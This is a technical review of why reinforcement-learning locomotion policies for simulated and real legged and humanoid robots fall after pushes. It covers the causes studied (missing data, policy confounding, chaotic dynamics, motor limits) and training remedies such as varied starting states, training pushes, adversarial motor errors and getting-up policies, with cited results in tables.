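| Backflip | 440 N (2.0 m/s) | 100 N (0.4 m/s) |
| Cartwheel | 200 N (0.9 m/s) | 470 N (2.1 m/s) |
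| Spinkick | 690 N (3.1 m/s) | 600 N (2.7 m/s) |

A push that adds 1.1 m/s is substantial for a walking person, and the runner withstood three times as much from behind. These policies had wide basins of attraction in at least some directions. Peng and colleagues judged their results comparable to or better than published figures for SAMCON, an earlier system that copies recorded motions using linear feedback. A policy may therefore not need a deep network to survive such pushes.

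Peng and colleagues suspect that much of this ability came from the noise in the policy's actions during training. The noise repeatedly moved the humanoid slightly off its path, which trained the policy to correct such errors. The linear and RBF policies of 2017 also trained with noisy actions, so noise alone may not explain the difference. But training could reduce the noise level in those policies, whereas Peng and colleagues kept the noise level fixed.

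Several other features of the training may have helped:

- Episodes started at random points in the recorded motion, so the policy practised every phase of the stride. These starts were still on the intended path, unlike those of a walker lying on the ground.
- An episode ended early only when a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground. A stumbling humanoid could therefore try to save itself, whereas the standard Hopper episode ends at a lean of 11 degrees.
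- The reward favoured matching the recorded pose, joint velocities and centre of mass at every step. This gives a displaced humanoid a reason to return to a particular motion, while the standard tasks mainly reward speed.
- The policy set target angles for PD controllers, which push a displaced joint back towards its target.
- The policy received a phase variable, which showed how far through the motion it should be.

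It is unknown which of these mattered. Peng and colleagues trained policies without random starts or without early termination, but they compared the returns and the undisturbed motions, not the response to pushes. Without random starts, for example, the humanoid made a small backwards hop instead of a backflip. Undisturbed, it walked well whichever feature was missing, with a normalised return between 0.97 and 0.98 in every case, so the return could hardly have shown a difference in recovery.

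The push test also has weaknesses. It used one phase of each motion and recorded the force at which the humanoid fell, not a success rate over many trials. Most of the paper's performance figures come from a single training run. The result also doesn't directly contradict the 2017 push tests, because the force in those tests is unknown and the robots, rewards and controllers differ.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

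*Robust Gymnasium* offers more than 60 tasks with disturbed observations, actions, rewards or physics. Its HalfCheetah experiments added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of PPO and SAC policies. For an angle reading, 0.1 radians is about 6 degrees. Returns fell quickly as the noise increased, especially for policies trained without noise. The paper reports mostly learning curves, so the exact drops in return are hard to compare with those on Walker2d.

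On Ant, PPO's return fell more with disturbances every 50 steps than with disturbances every 100. In another test, a language model received the robot's observation and reward and generated a falsified observation. This lowered performance more than random errors from the same range. But PCRPO, a safe-learning method, scored higher on Walker2d when training included disturbances than when it didn't.

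These experiments measure returns under continuing disturbances or changed physics, not how often a robot recovers from a single push. Users could build a single-push test with the software, which lets them choose when a disturbance occurs.

Current humanoid research measures push recovery more directly. In *ADP*, the best policy recovered in 91.4 percent of trials, averaged over four push directions, when pushes changed the robot's velocity by 3.0 m/s. Its average recovery rate stayed above 80 percent for pushes of up to 115.5 newton-seconds, which corresponds to a velocity change of 3.5 m/s for this robot. After a sideways push, one of the comparison policies regained its posture but may have kept rocking, which a test based on posture alone could miss.

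*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) tests whether a simulated Unitree H1-2 humanoid can get up from squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. The robot stood up in 93.4 percent of 10,000 trials, taking 5 seconds on average. In most failures, it got stuck against the ground in a position it couldn't leave before the episode ended. While standing, it used its ankles against weak pushes and its hips against stronger ones, then took a step, and finally braced itself with its hands.

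These success rates come from policies trained for disturbances or recovery, so they do not show how a policy trained only for speed would react. Humanoid training now commonly includes pushes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), the strongest setting pushes the robot every 1 to 3 seconds. Fast versions of SAC and TD3 learned to walk under these conditions, while PPO struggled.

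The controller that best withstands pushes as strong as those in training may not be the best against stronger ones. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, training pushes reached 150 N, and test pushes, which lasted 0.1 seconds, reached 300 N. The controller with the highest success rate up to 150 N did not have the highest rate above 150 N. After a 190 N push from the front left, the baseline policies fell, but a policy that adjusted the stiffness of each leg recovered.

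How disturbances are added during training also matters. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tests humanoids on soft ground and with altered feet, along with sensor errors and pushes. Its method, which makes the torque disturbances in training depend on the robot's state, kept the robot walking with every training seed. A baseline trained with a different kind of injected disturbance did worse than ordinary training with varied physics. Because the test changes the ground and pushes the robot at the same time, it can't show how much of the difference comes from recovery from pushes.

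### Which policies fail, and after how large a disturbance

Failures are best established for standard neural-network policies on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. Lan and colleagues tested takeovers, in which a policy has to continue from another policy's working gait. Across takeovers from every algorithm they tested, PPO policies on these three tasks failed in 57 to 93 percent of cases and SAC policies in 15 to 84 percent. Ant policies failed in at most 10 percent. The perturbation in these tests is the change of gait, so it has no single size.

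Zhao and colleagues found that Walker2d policies trained by PPO lost 32 percent of their return with observation noise at a level of 0.2, and 43 percent with action noise at the same level. At 0.4, they lost about three-quarters with either kind of noise. The losses from observation noise provide little evidence of how well the policies would recover from a push.

None of these tests establishes how many metres per second a push must add before a standard Walker2d or Hopper policy usually falls. The evidence that narrow training leaves linear and RBF policies fragile is the 2017 distance plots and video, which don't give recovery rates. Raffin and colleagues found that open-loop oscillators also lost return under random pushes, but they didn't measure a recovery rate either.

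Some policies trained without pushes can still withstand them. The walking humanoid of Peng and colleagues survived a push of 1.1 m/s from behind, and their runner survived one of 3.2 m/s. A claim that a learned policy fails after a small push therefore has to include the robot, the training set-up and the size of the push.

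## Why a high-scoring policy can fail after a small push

When a walker earns a high return but falls over after a light push, the push has moved it outside its basin of attraction. The basin may be narrow for several reasons. The policy may never have trained in states like the one the push put it in. It may have learned to rely on a pattern that holds only while the walker follows its usual path. The walker and policy together may amplify small differences. Or the motors may be too weak for any controller to prevent the fall. A tester needs to know which cause applies, because more varied training can supply missing data but won't help if the motors are too weak.

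### Actions in states that training never visited

The policy gradient is an average over visited states, so a state that no rollout reaches has no effect on the weights. Random search also scores a set of weights only on its rollouts. The policy still outputs an action in an unvisited state, but that action is an extrapolation that depends on the policy's formula.

| Policy | Output far from the training data |
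|---|---|
| Linear | Keeps changing at the same rate |
| RBF | Stays bounded but rises and falls irregularly |
| Network with ReLU units | Becomes linear, with a slope that depends on the direction |
| Network with tanh units | Levels off at a constant |

In practice, motor limits cap all of these outputs. A linear policy that corrects a small lean corrects a larger one more strongly, up to full torque, which is often sensible.

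The training data may not determine a linear policy's weights. Suppose that during an undisturbed gait, a walker's hip angle is always twice its torso tilt, and that one motor's torque is $w_1 \times \text{tilt} + w_2 \times \text{hip}$. The weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (3, −1) then give identical torques throughout the gait, so all three policies earn the same return without a push. If a push tilts the torso by 0.1 radians and leaves the hip angle unchanged, the torque changes by 0.1 with the first pair, 0 with the second and 0.3 with the third.

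Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, note that data determine a linear function only if they have full rank, meaning that no input is a fixed combination of the others. Noise in the actions and starting states prevents exact relationships like the one in the example. But if two readings almost always move together, the return depends little on how the policy divides weight between them.

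An RBF policy's features are sines, which stay between −1 and 1 however far the robot is from its usual path. When an observation is three bandwidths away from every training observation, its features are almost unrelated to those seen in training. The action is then the policy's constant term plus an essentially arbitrary amount, which may push the robot the wrong way.

Sine features can also be sensitive to small changes. In *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) trained SAC on eight DeepMind Control tasks, with either trainable sines or ReLU units in the critic's first layer. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Moderate observation noise moved the sine features by an average squared distance of 209 and the ReLU features by 40, so the sine features moved a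 little over twice as far. The sines had sped up learning on some tasks, but this advantage disappeared under moderate noise.

This is only indirect evidence about RBF policies, because the sines were in the critic, not the policy. Training also raised the sines' frequencies, which cannot happen in the 2017 RBF policies because their frequencies are fixed. Those RBF policies withstood pushes better than linear ones.

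Networks with ReLU units extrapolate much like linear policies. Xu and colleagues found that the networks' outputs became almost exactly linear just outside the training data, along any straight line leading away from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks trained on squared error. Even when the correct function was linear, the networks extrapolated badly if the training data covered only some directions or held one input constant. The default Swimmer task nearly holds an input constant, because every episode starts within 0.1 radians of the same heading.

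Networks with tanh units tend towards a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). However, a network may not behave like its individual units. In a test reported by *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the output of a GELU network diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other.

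Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied networks with image and text inputs in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs often moved towards a single constant, the best guess a network could make without using its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the networks' constant terms largely determined the output. A walking policy that behaved this way would send the motors much the same torques whichever way the robot was falling. Kang and colleagues did not test control tasks, and their networks learned from correct answers, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide.

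If missing data causes these failures, they should occur mostly in states unlike those in training. Lan and colleagues' relay tests, in which one policy takes over from another, fit this pattern. The team plotted states from six humanoid policies in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar states close together, and found almost no overlap between policies. Each policy held the upper body in its own fixed posture, so a policy taking over started in an unfamiliar posture and had to correct it without losing balance.

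A low estimate of future reward from the critic may warn of failure. When SAC humanoids took over from other SAC humanoids, the estimate averaged 103 in states from which they went on to fail and 305 in states from which they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own states. But the ranges for failures and successes overlapped widely. The successful policies also earned nearly as much as the ones they replaced, so a low estimate partly reflects unfamiliarity. The Atari networks tested by Witty and colleagues instead overestimated their reward in unfamiliar states, so a high estimate does not show that a state is safe.

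### Policy confounding

A policy can also fail because it has learned to ignore information that it needs only when something goes wrong. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call the cause policy confounding. The policy determines which states the agent visits, which can create correlations that disappear when the agent leaves its usual path.

Their definition starts from a representation $\Phi(s)$, the part of the state that the policy actually uses. A representation is sufficient under a policy $\pi$ if, in every state that $\pi$ visits and for every action it might take there,

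$$R(s,a) = R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid s,a) = \Pr{}^{\pi}(\Phi(s')\mid \Phi(s),a)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. In other words, knowing $\Phi(s)$ is enough to predict the reward and the next representation. A representation that works in general has to satisfy both equations in all states, including those that $\pi$ never visits.

The Frozen T-Maze shows the difference. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, indicates which of two goals is correct. Reaching the correct goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can always see its location, but it has to remember the signal's colour.

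A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once it has chosen a path, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because under its own policy it is on the upper path only if the signal was green.

Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that has seen green and slides to the lower path acts as if the signal had been purple and goes to the wrong goal. It could have reached the lower path after a green signal in the original maze, but under its trained policy it never did.

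Confounding can be expressed as a difference between observing a situation and creating it:

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

The left side is the reward when the policy reaches the situation by itself. The "do" on the right means that an experimenter sets the variables in $\Phi(s)$ directly, regardless of the rest of the state. An agent that reaches the green goal by following its policy always earns +1, but one placed there by the experimenter earns +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The definition also covers the corresponding difference in the probabilities of the next representation.

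Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN, a method that learns from stored experience, on this maze and two others, with ten seeds each. PPO's return in the altered mazes rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one path, while its return in the original mazes stayed high. DQN kept performing optimally in both versions, because its stored experience came from many earlier policies. When it stored only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, it also began to fail in the altered T-Maze.

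To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues swapped only its colour in the agents' memory and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start.

One of the mazes, Diversion, shows that confounding doesn't require memory. The agent always sees its row and column, but its usual path stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in. When an obstacle forces it into the bottom row, it fails. This case is closer to locomotion, where the observation usually contains the joint angles and velocities that the policy needs.

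Random actions helped in some of the mazes. DQN coped with the altered T-Maze at a 10 percent exploration rate, even when it used the small store. Replacing 20 percent of PPO's actions with random ones worked in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but did not help in Key2Door, where the agent must collect a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end.

Figures from *Breaking Habits*, a follow-up by Suau, suggest why. In its two-action version of Key2Door, an agent that moves at random has the key 83 percent of the time when it is next to the door. An agent that chooses the right action 90 percent of the time has the key there 99.9 percent of the time, so noise at that level produces almost no experience of reaching the door without the key.

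The follow-up also found that the choice between advantages and action values affects confounding. An action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after an action, and the advantage subtracts the average for states that look the same to the policy. Suau proved that

$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\big)$$

where $P$ is the share of this state and action among all those with the same representation, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the others. The more common a combination is, the smaller its advantage becomes. For the 90 percent agent, moving towards the door has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. The rare failure therefore counts about 165 times as much as a routine success.

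PPO trained with advantages did well in all three altered mazes, while PPO trained with action values did not. In Key2Door, however, normalising the advantages in each batch, as most PPO software does by default, undid the benefit. If a batch contains only routine successes, all its advantages are tiny, and dividing by their standard deviation makes them large.

The clearest cases of policy confounding come from these small mazes, and applying the idea to locomotion is an inference. Suau and colleagues did not test realistic tasks. They interpret the failures found by Lan and colleagues as a simple form of confounding, but missing data could explain those failures equally well. As in the earlier example, a walking policy might use the hip angle in place of the torso tilt, which would work until a push broke the relationship between them.

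Changes in performance during training can help distinguish missing data from confounding. A policy that never had the relevant data should recover poorly throughout training. With confounding, recovery may improve at first and then get worse, while the return without pushes stays high.

### Small differences that grow

Even in familiar states, a policy may not bring the robot back to exactly the same path. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

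$$\lambda_1 \approx \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

Here $d_0$ is the distance between two almost identical starting states, and $d_t$ is the distance between the two trajectories after $t$ steps. The exponent $\lambda_1$ is the limit of the right-hand side as $d_0$ shrinks to zero and $t$ grows. The trajectories converge if $\lambda_1$ is negative, but if it is positive, the distance between them grows exponentially while it is small. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state. Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic if its largest exponent is positive but the sum of all of them is negative. Nearby trajectories then separate but stay within a limited region, called a chaotic attractor.

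They trained SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3 on seven DeepMind Control tasks, with three seeds each. From each of 20 starting states, they tracked how differences of 0.0001 grew over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small. They also measured the exponents with the motors inactive.

- With no actions, the largest exponent was zero on every task.
- SAC and TD3 were stable on the three simple tasks, which involve moving a point mass, balancing a pole and swinging a pole up. DreamerV3 was mildly chaotic on them.
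- All three methods were chaotic on the four locomotion tasks, in which a walker stands, walks or runs and a cheetah runs.

DreamerV3's exponent for walking was 0.161. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to about 1 in 57 steps.

A walker can have a positive Lyapunov exponent without falling. DreamerV3 averaged 949 out of a possible 1,000 on this task. Two walkers that start almost identically may soon have different feet on the ground, so their states are far apart although both are walking well. A chaotic attractor can consist entirely of working strides that never repeat exactly. If the gait were a stable limit cycle, a tiny nudge would at most leave the walker slightly out of step. That difference wouldn't keep growing, so the exponent would be zero.

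Young and Pugeault conclude that these policies cannot account for arbitrarily small changes in state. That is true if the goal is to return to the original trajectory, but recovery only requires a return to the gait.

Their reward measurements are more worrying. When SAC controlled the walker, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees or less clearly changed the total reward, although the average was good. They do not report how many of the low-scoring walkers fell and how many only slowed down.

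A tester can look for this kind of sensitivity by repeating a push with tiny changes to its strength or timing. Tiny differences determine whether the robot falls at the edge of any basin, but if falls and recoveries are mixed over a wide range of push strengths, sensitive dynamics are a likely cause.

Young and Pugeault also proposed a remedy for DreamerV3. Their version uses its learned model to predict three possible futures from each state and penalises the policy for differences between them. The table shows the results without observation noise.

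| Task | Exponent, original | Exponent, with penalty | Return, original | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
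| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. With noisy observations, the penalty improved the return on four of the six tasks tested. But these gains don't match the changes in the exponent. The exponent fell most for the standing walker, whose return under noise hardly changed, and rose for the pole swing-up, whose return improved. The penalty may therefore help in some way other than lowering the exponent. Young and Pugeault did not test whether it helps robots recover from pushes.

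### States from which no controller can recover

Sometimes the policy is not at fault. The pendulum with a 5 Nm motor shows where the limit lies. Suppose a push sets it moving from upright at $\omega$ radians per second. The motor has to stop it before it leans about 31 degrees ($\theta^* = 0.535$ radians), where gravity matches full torque. If the motor uses full torque from the start, the fastest fall it can stop is given by

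$$\tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 = 5\,\theta^* - 9.81\,(1-\cos\theta^*)$$

This gives a speed of 1.6 radians per second, or 1.6 m/s for a weight on a 1 m rod. After a harder push, no controller can stop the fall, although one could swing the pendulum back up later. The linear rule described earlier already uses full torque throughout such a fall, so more training would not help it resist a harder push.

A walker has too many joints and contacts for a calculation this simple, so a tester has to look for another controller that recovers from the same state. Such controllers were available from the start in the relay tests, so the body can't be the main cause of the failures in those tests.

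### Telling the causes apart

The most informative test is to retrain the policy from the states where it failed, with the same policy class, algorithm and reward. If the new policy recovers, the body and the policy class both allow recovery, and the original training data probably covered too few states. If it still fails, the tester should try a larger policy and longer training before concluding that the body can't recover.

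Lan and colleagues nearly made this comparison. They trained up to 16 extra SAC policies, then trained a new SAC policy, starting about 90 percent of its training rollouts from states the extra policies had visited. They then tested the new policy on states from the SAC policies used in the original relay tests.

| Task | Failures, ordinary SAC | Starts from 1 extra policy | From 4 | From 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
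| Humanoid | 38.0% | 55.7% | 24.0% | 13.2% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 28.6% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.6% | 4.4% |

Adding states from 16 extra policies to training cut the failure rate by about two-thirds on Humanoid and by more on the other robots, so most of the original failures came from narrow training. Adding states from only one extra policy made the humanoid worse, perhaps because it overfitted to that policy's gait. Even the broader training left some states uncovered, so the new humanoids still failed 58 percent of the time when they took over from PPO policies trained to withstand altered observations, compared with 84 percent for ordinary SAC.

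The 2017 tests by Rajeswaran and colleagues show that linear and RBF policies can learn to recover, but the comparison is looser because the modified tasks differed from the standard ones in more than their starting states.

Retraining cannot separate missing data from policy confounding, because varied starts both add new states and break misleading correlations. Other comparisons can help:

| Comparison | Result to look for | Likely cause | Where researchers have made it |
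|---|---|---|---|
| Test policies saved at different stages of training | Recovery improves, then gets worse | Confounding | Mazes |
| Change one reading and hold the others fixed | The action ignores a reading that it needs | Confounding | Mazes |
| Repeat a push with tiny variations | Mixed outcomes over a wide range of strengths | Sensitive dynamics | Locomotion, but only with tiny state changes and without counting recoveries |
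| Let other controllers take over from the failed state | One of them recovers | The policy or its training, not the body | Locomotion, in relay tests |

In the first comparison, an early walking policy may recover better simply because it moves more slowly. Comparing policies that walk at similar speeds reduces this problem.

The second comparison is easier with a linear policy, because the effect of each reading is given by its weight, which is the same in every state. A linear policy can't use the torso tilt in one part of the stride and ignore it in another, as the maze agents did with the signal, but it can still give the tilt too little weight everywhere.

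## Training a policy to recover

The first remedy to try for a policy that can't recover is to start some training episodes in unusual states, so that it has to learn what to do there.

### Wider starting states

Rajeswaran and colleagues modified the tasks so that some walkers started on the ground, swimmers and ants started facing random directions, and falls did not end episodes. Mixing fallen and upright starts kept the walker from losing one skill while training on the other.

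Without a termination condition, the reward has to make lying down worse than walking. For the hopper and the walker, the reward per step became

$$r = v - 3\,(h - h_{\text{des}})^2 - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is the height of the torso, $h_{\text{des}}$ is the desired height and $a$ is the action. Suppose the desired height is 1.2 m. A walker lying with its torso at 0.2 m loses 3 points per step, as much as it would earn by running at 3 m/s. Halfway up, the penalty is 0.75, and 10 cm below the target it is only 0.03. The formula therefore pays most for the first part of the rise and barely punishes the bobbing of a normal gait. Running all six motors at full torque costs 0.6 points per step, so a walker that struggles to its feet soon earns the effort back. There is no survival bonus, so a robot that only stands earns nothing.

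The swimmer's reward instead subtracts 0.1 times the heading error in radians. A swimmer facing 90 degrees off course loses 0.16 points per step, a little under half of what a good swimmer earns from its speed. The published formula for Ant has a height term but no heading term, so an ant that faces the wrong way loses reward only through its lack of forward progress.

This recipe needs no new algorithm, but its returns can't be compared with benchmark scores. An untrained walker also spends much of its early training on the floor, where it learns nothing about walking. Because the rewards and robots changed too, we can't tell from the 2017 results how much the varied starts helped by themselves.

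A later experiment on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid isolates the effect of the starting states. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, made 40,000 lying postures by randomising the joint angles, dropping the robot from half a metre and letting it settle for 10 seconds. They trained policies on half of these postures and tested on the other half. They also trained policies from a single standard posture for each task.

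| Task | Success, varied postures | Success, one posture |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up from the back | 95.3% | 65.4% |
| Rolling from the front onto the back | 94.4% | 37.3% |
| Both in sequence, from the front | 92.1% | 30.3% |

### How much policy the harder task needs

On the modified walker, the RBF policy with 500 features did best, ahead of a neural network. The linear policy got up but walked less efficiently.

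A linear policy uses the same weights on the ground as in every stride, so adjusting them to lift the torso off the floor also changes the gait. Random sine features let a policy respond differently in the two situations. The harder task was therefore a reason to add random features, but not a clear reason to train a hidden layer.

The linear policy's lower score on HalfCheetah was due to its training, and its weaker gait may be too. Running random search on the modified walker could show whether a better linear policy exists there as well.

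### Pushes during training

Starting a robot on the floor teaches it to get up, but gives it no practice reacting when something knocks it off balance. To provide that practice, the simulator can push the robot at random times, usually by suddenly changing its velocity.

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*, trained a 64.5 kg humanoid with very strong pushes every 15 to 20 seconds. Each push changed the robot's velocity by up to 5 m/s along one axis and 3 m/s along the other, and its turning rate by up to 4 radians per second. These pushes can knock the robot down, and the long interval gives it time to get up and walk again.

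In simulated tests, a force of 1,600 to 2,000 N pushed the robot's torso for 0.3 seconds. On its own, this push would change the robot's velocity by 7 to 9 m/s. After the fall, the robot had to be upright within 5 seconds and then return to its commanded speed, which it did in 97 percent of trials. This figure measures recovery after a fall, not how hard a push the robot can take without falling.

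Fu and colleagues did not compare training with and without pushes, so how much the pushes contributed is unknown. Another of their comparisons suggests that pushes and a simple reward are not enough for recovery. The full reward includes a score for resembling example motions of walking and getting up. A policy trained without this score recovered from only 8 percent of the pushes and never got up from a settled position on the ground. But it followed speed commands more accurately in ordinary walking, with a typical error of 0.07 m/s against 0.13 m/s for the full policy. Each result comes from a single training run.

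Milder disturbances may not require any pushes in training, as the simulated runner of Peng and colleagues showed.

### Random and worst-case errors in the actions

Adding random noise to the actions is even easier, and it made Zhao and colleagues' walkers more tolerant of such noise. But random disturbances don't protect a controller against every kind of error, and in some systems they make it more fragile.

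Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a well-known example from control theory, an unstable system with two state variables whose controller receives only a noisy reading of one of them. The controller with the lowest average cost keeps the system stable only if the motor delivers between 98.0 and 100.07 percent of the commanded force, a range called the gain margin. A gradient search found a policy whose average cost was 8 percent higher and whose margin was almost as narrow, from 96.3 to 101.1 percent. Linear quadratic regulators, which observe the full state, have provably good margins, so the fragility here comes from incomplete and noisy sensing.

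Adding stronger random forces to the system narrows the margins further, probably because larger forces favour a controller that reacts more strongly to each reading and so overcorrects when the motor is even slightly too strong.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the action by $1 + \delta$, with $\delta$ drawn at random between $-b$ and $b$. If a policy is close to instability, some draws make it unstable and its cost becomes enormous, so training moves away from such policies. As $b$ rose from 0 to 0.4, the margins widened and the average cost went up. The same happened in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. A user can therefore choose $b$ to trade performance for a wider margin.

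Both examples are small linear systems, and their policies have four and six parameters. The standard locomotion tasks give the policy nearly the full state, so the problem may be less severe there. A wider margin protects against a badly calibrated motor, which changes the physics, as well as against pushes.

Training can search for the motor error that does the most damage instead of drawing one at random. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) did this in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. They first trained TD3 for 5 million steps on a fixed set of recordings of expert policies, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The recordings contained no motor errors, and the penalty discouraged the unusual actions that might compensate for one.

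Each policy was then trained in the simulator for another million steps. In part of this training, each motor's torque was too high or too low by a fixed percentage, up to 30 percent on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 50 percent on Ant. An evolutionary search had picked these percentages to reduce the original policy's performance as much as possible. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

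| Task | Test condition | Fixed data only | Further training, no errors | Further training, random errors | Further training, worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No errors | 111.1 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper | Random errors | 62.9 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper | Worst-case errors | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | No errors | 96.6 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Random errors | 75.0 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
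| HalfCheetah | Worst-case errors | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | No errors | 119.9 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant | Random errors | 86.6 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant | Worst-case errors | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Training with worst-case errors gave the best score under worst-case errors on every robot, and training with random errors gave the best score under random errors. The gains carried over only partly to the other kind of error. On HalfCheetah, training with worst-case errors raised the worst-case score from 12 to 55 but did not improve the random-error score, which was 75.0 before and 73.8 after.

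The hopper became more robust, but its undisturbed score fell from 111 to 84. Most of this loss came from continuing to train, since further training without any errors also lowered the score, to 88.5.

Policies trained from scratch with worst-case errors did much worse, scoring 57 on Hopper, 28 on HalfCheetah and 24 on Ant in the worst case. Ayabe and colleagues compare the efficiency of the two approaches by counting only the steps taken in the simulator, which leaves out the pretraining and the production of the expert recordings.

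They also tried raising the share of disturbed actions when the policy's score improved and lowering it when the score dropped. After 3 million steps, this adjusted schedule gave undisturbed scores of 97.5 on Hopper, 93.0 on HalfCheetah and 130.8 on Ant. When the share rose steadily regardless of progress, the scores were 76.5, 88.7 and 123.7. The worst-case scores were nearly the same under both schedules. On Hopper, however, the undisturbed score under the adjusted schedule went from 100 to 75 and back to 98 at successive checkpoints, so its advantage there may be partly luck.

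### Restarts from states that other policies reach

Starting states chosen by a designer can miss positions that robots land in, as SafeExplorer's face-up starts did for the ant. Taking the starting states from other policies' rollouts can fix this. It worked for Lan and colleagues but required 16 extra policies. Corrective demonstrations play a similar role for policies that imitate demonstrations.

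Fu and colleagues needed only one extra policy, which copied human motions in the simulator. They saved its rollouts as a library of starting states. Half of the training robots started at a random moment in a getting-up motion, anywhere from flat on the ground to nearly upright. The others started from any point in the walking or getting-up recordings. A robot could therefore practise the end of a motion before it had learned the beginning.

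A controller trained to follow a single getting-up motion succeeded every time from that motion's starting pose but only 49.7 percent of the time from random fallen positions. The full policy succeeded in 98.3 percent of trials from the same random positions.

With a large library, some starting states are more useful than others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniReLo*, trained the G1 on flat ground, gravel and two slopes, and chose each combination of fallen pose $j$ and terrain $k$ with a probability proportional to

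$$\lambda_v\,(1 - \hat V_{j,k}) + \lambda_i\, I_j + \frac{\lambda_u}{\sqrt{N_{j,k} + 1}}$$

where the $\lambda$ values are weights. The first term favours combinations with a low recent return $\hat V$. The second favours poses whose success rate varies a lot between terrains, as measured by the variance $I_j$. The last favours combinations that the robot has rarely tried, where $N$ is the number of attempts so far. Choosing starts uniformly instead lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points on flat ground and by 24 on a 15-degree slope. The choice of starts thus mattered most where recovery was hardest.

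### Humanoid robots that get up

Getting up is a practical problem for real humanoids. He and colleagues report that robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and people had to help after 25 of those falls. Getting up isn't a repeating motion like a gait, and it may need support from the arms, knees or back. The torso may also have to tilt further down before it rises, so a reward for height can at first penalize the right movement.

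He et al. dealt with this in two stages. First they let the simulated robot find any motion that got it up, starting from one posture and with almost no limits on speed or torque. That motion took less than a second and would have been unsafe on a real robot. They then slowed it down eightfold and trained a second policy to follow it smoothly from varied postures and on varied ground. Training with all the requirements at once failed completely.

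HumanUP uses one policy to roll the robot onto its back and another to get it up from there. On six indoor and outdoor surfaces, rolling over succeeded in 98.3 percent of trials and getting up in 78.3 percent. If the two steps are independent, a robot lying on its front would get up about 77 percent of the time. The manufacturer's controller got the robot up from its back in 41.7 percent of trials and can't get it up from its front.

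In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used no example motion. Their method, HoST, starts the robot on flat ground, on a slope, against a wall or with its trunk on a platform. Early in training, an upward force of up to 200 N helps the robot once its trunk is nearly vertical, and the force shrinks as the robot improves. Without this force, policies failed in every setting except the platform.

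HoST's reward has more than 25 terms, covering things like knee angles, foot spacing and joint acceleration, while the 2017 walker's has three. Policies trained with a single value function for all the terms never stood up, so Huang and colleagues trained a separate value function for each of four groups of terms. On the real G1, the finished controllers succeeded in all 20 trials.

*ReLoco* uses one policy for walking, running and getting up. The real robot was kicked 47 times while standing. It fell 34 times and got up every time, stayed on its feet after five kicks, and had a hardware safety stop after the other eight. Counting these stops as failures gives a success rate of 83 percent. The strength of the kicks was not measured, so the test doesn't show how hard a push the robot can take.

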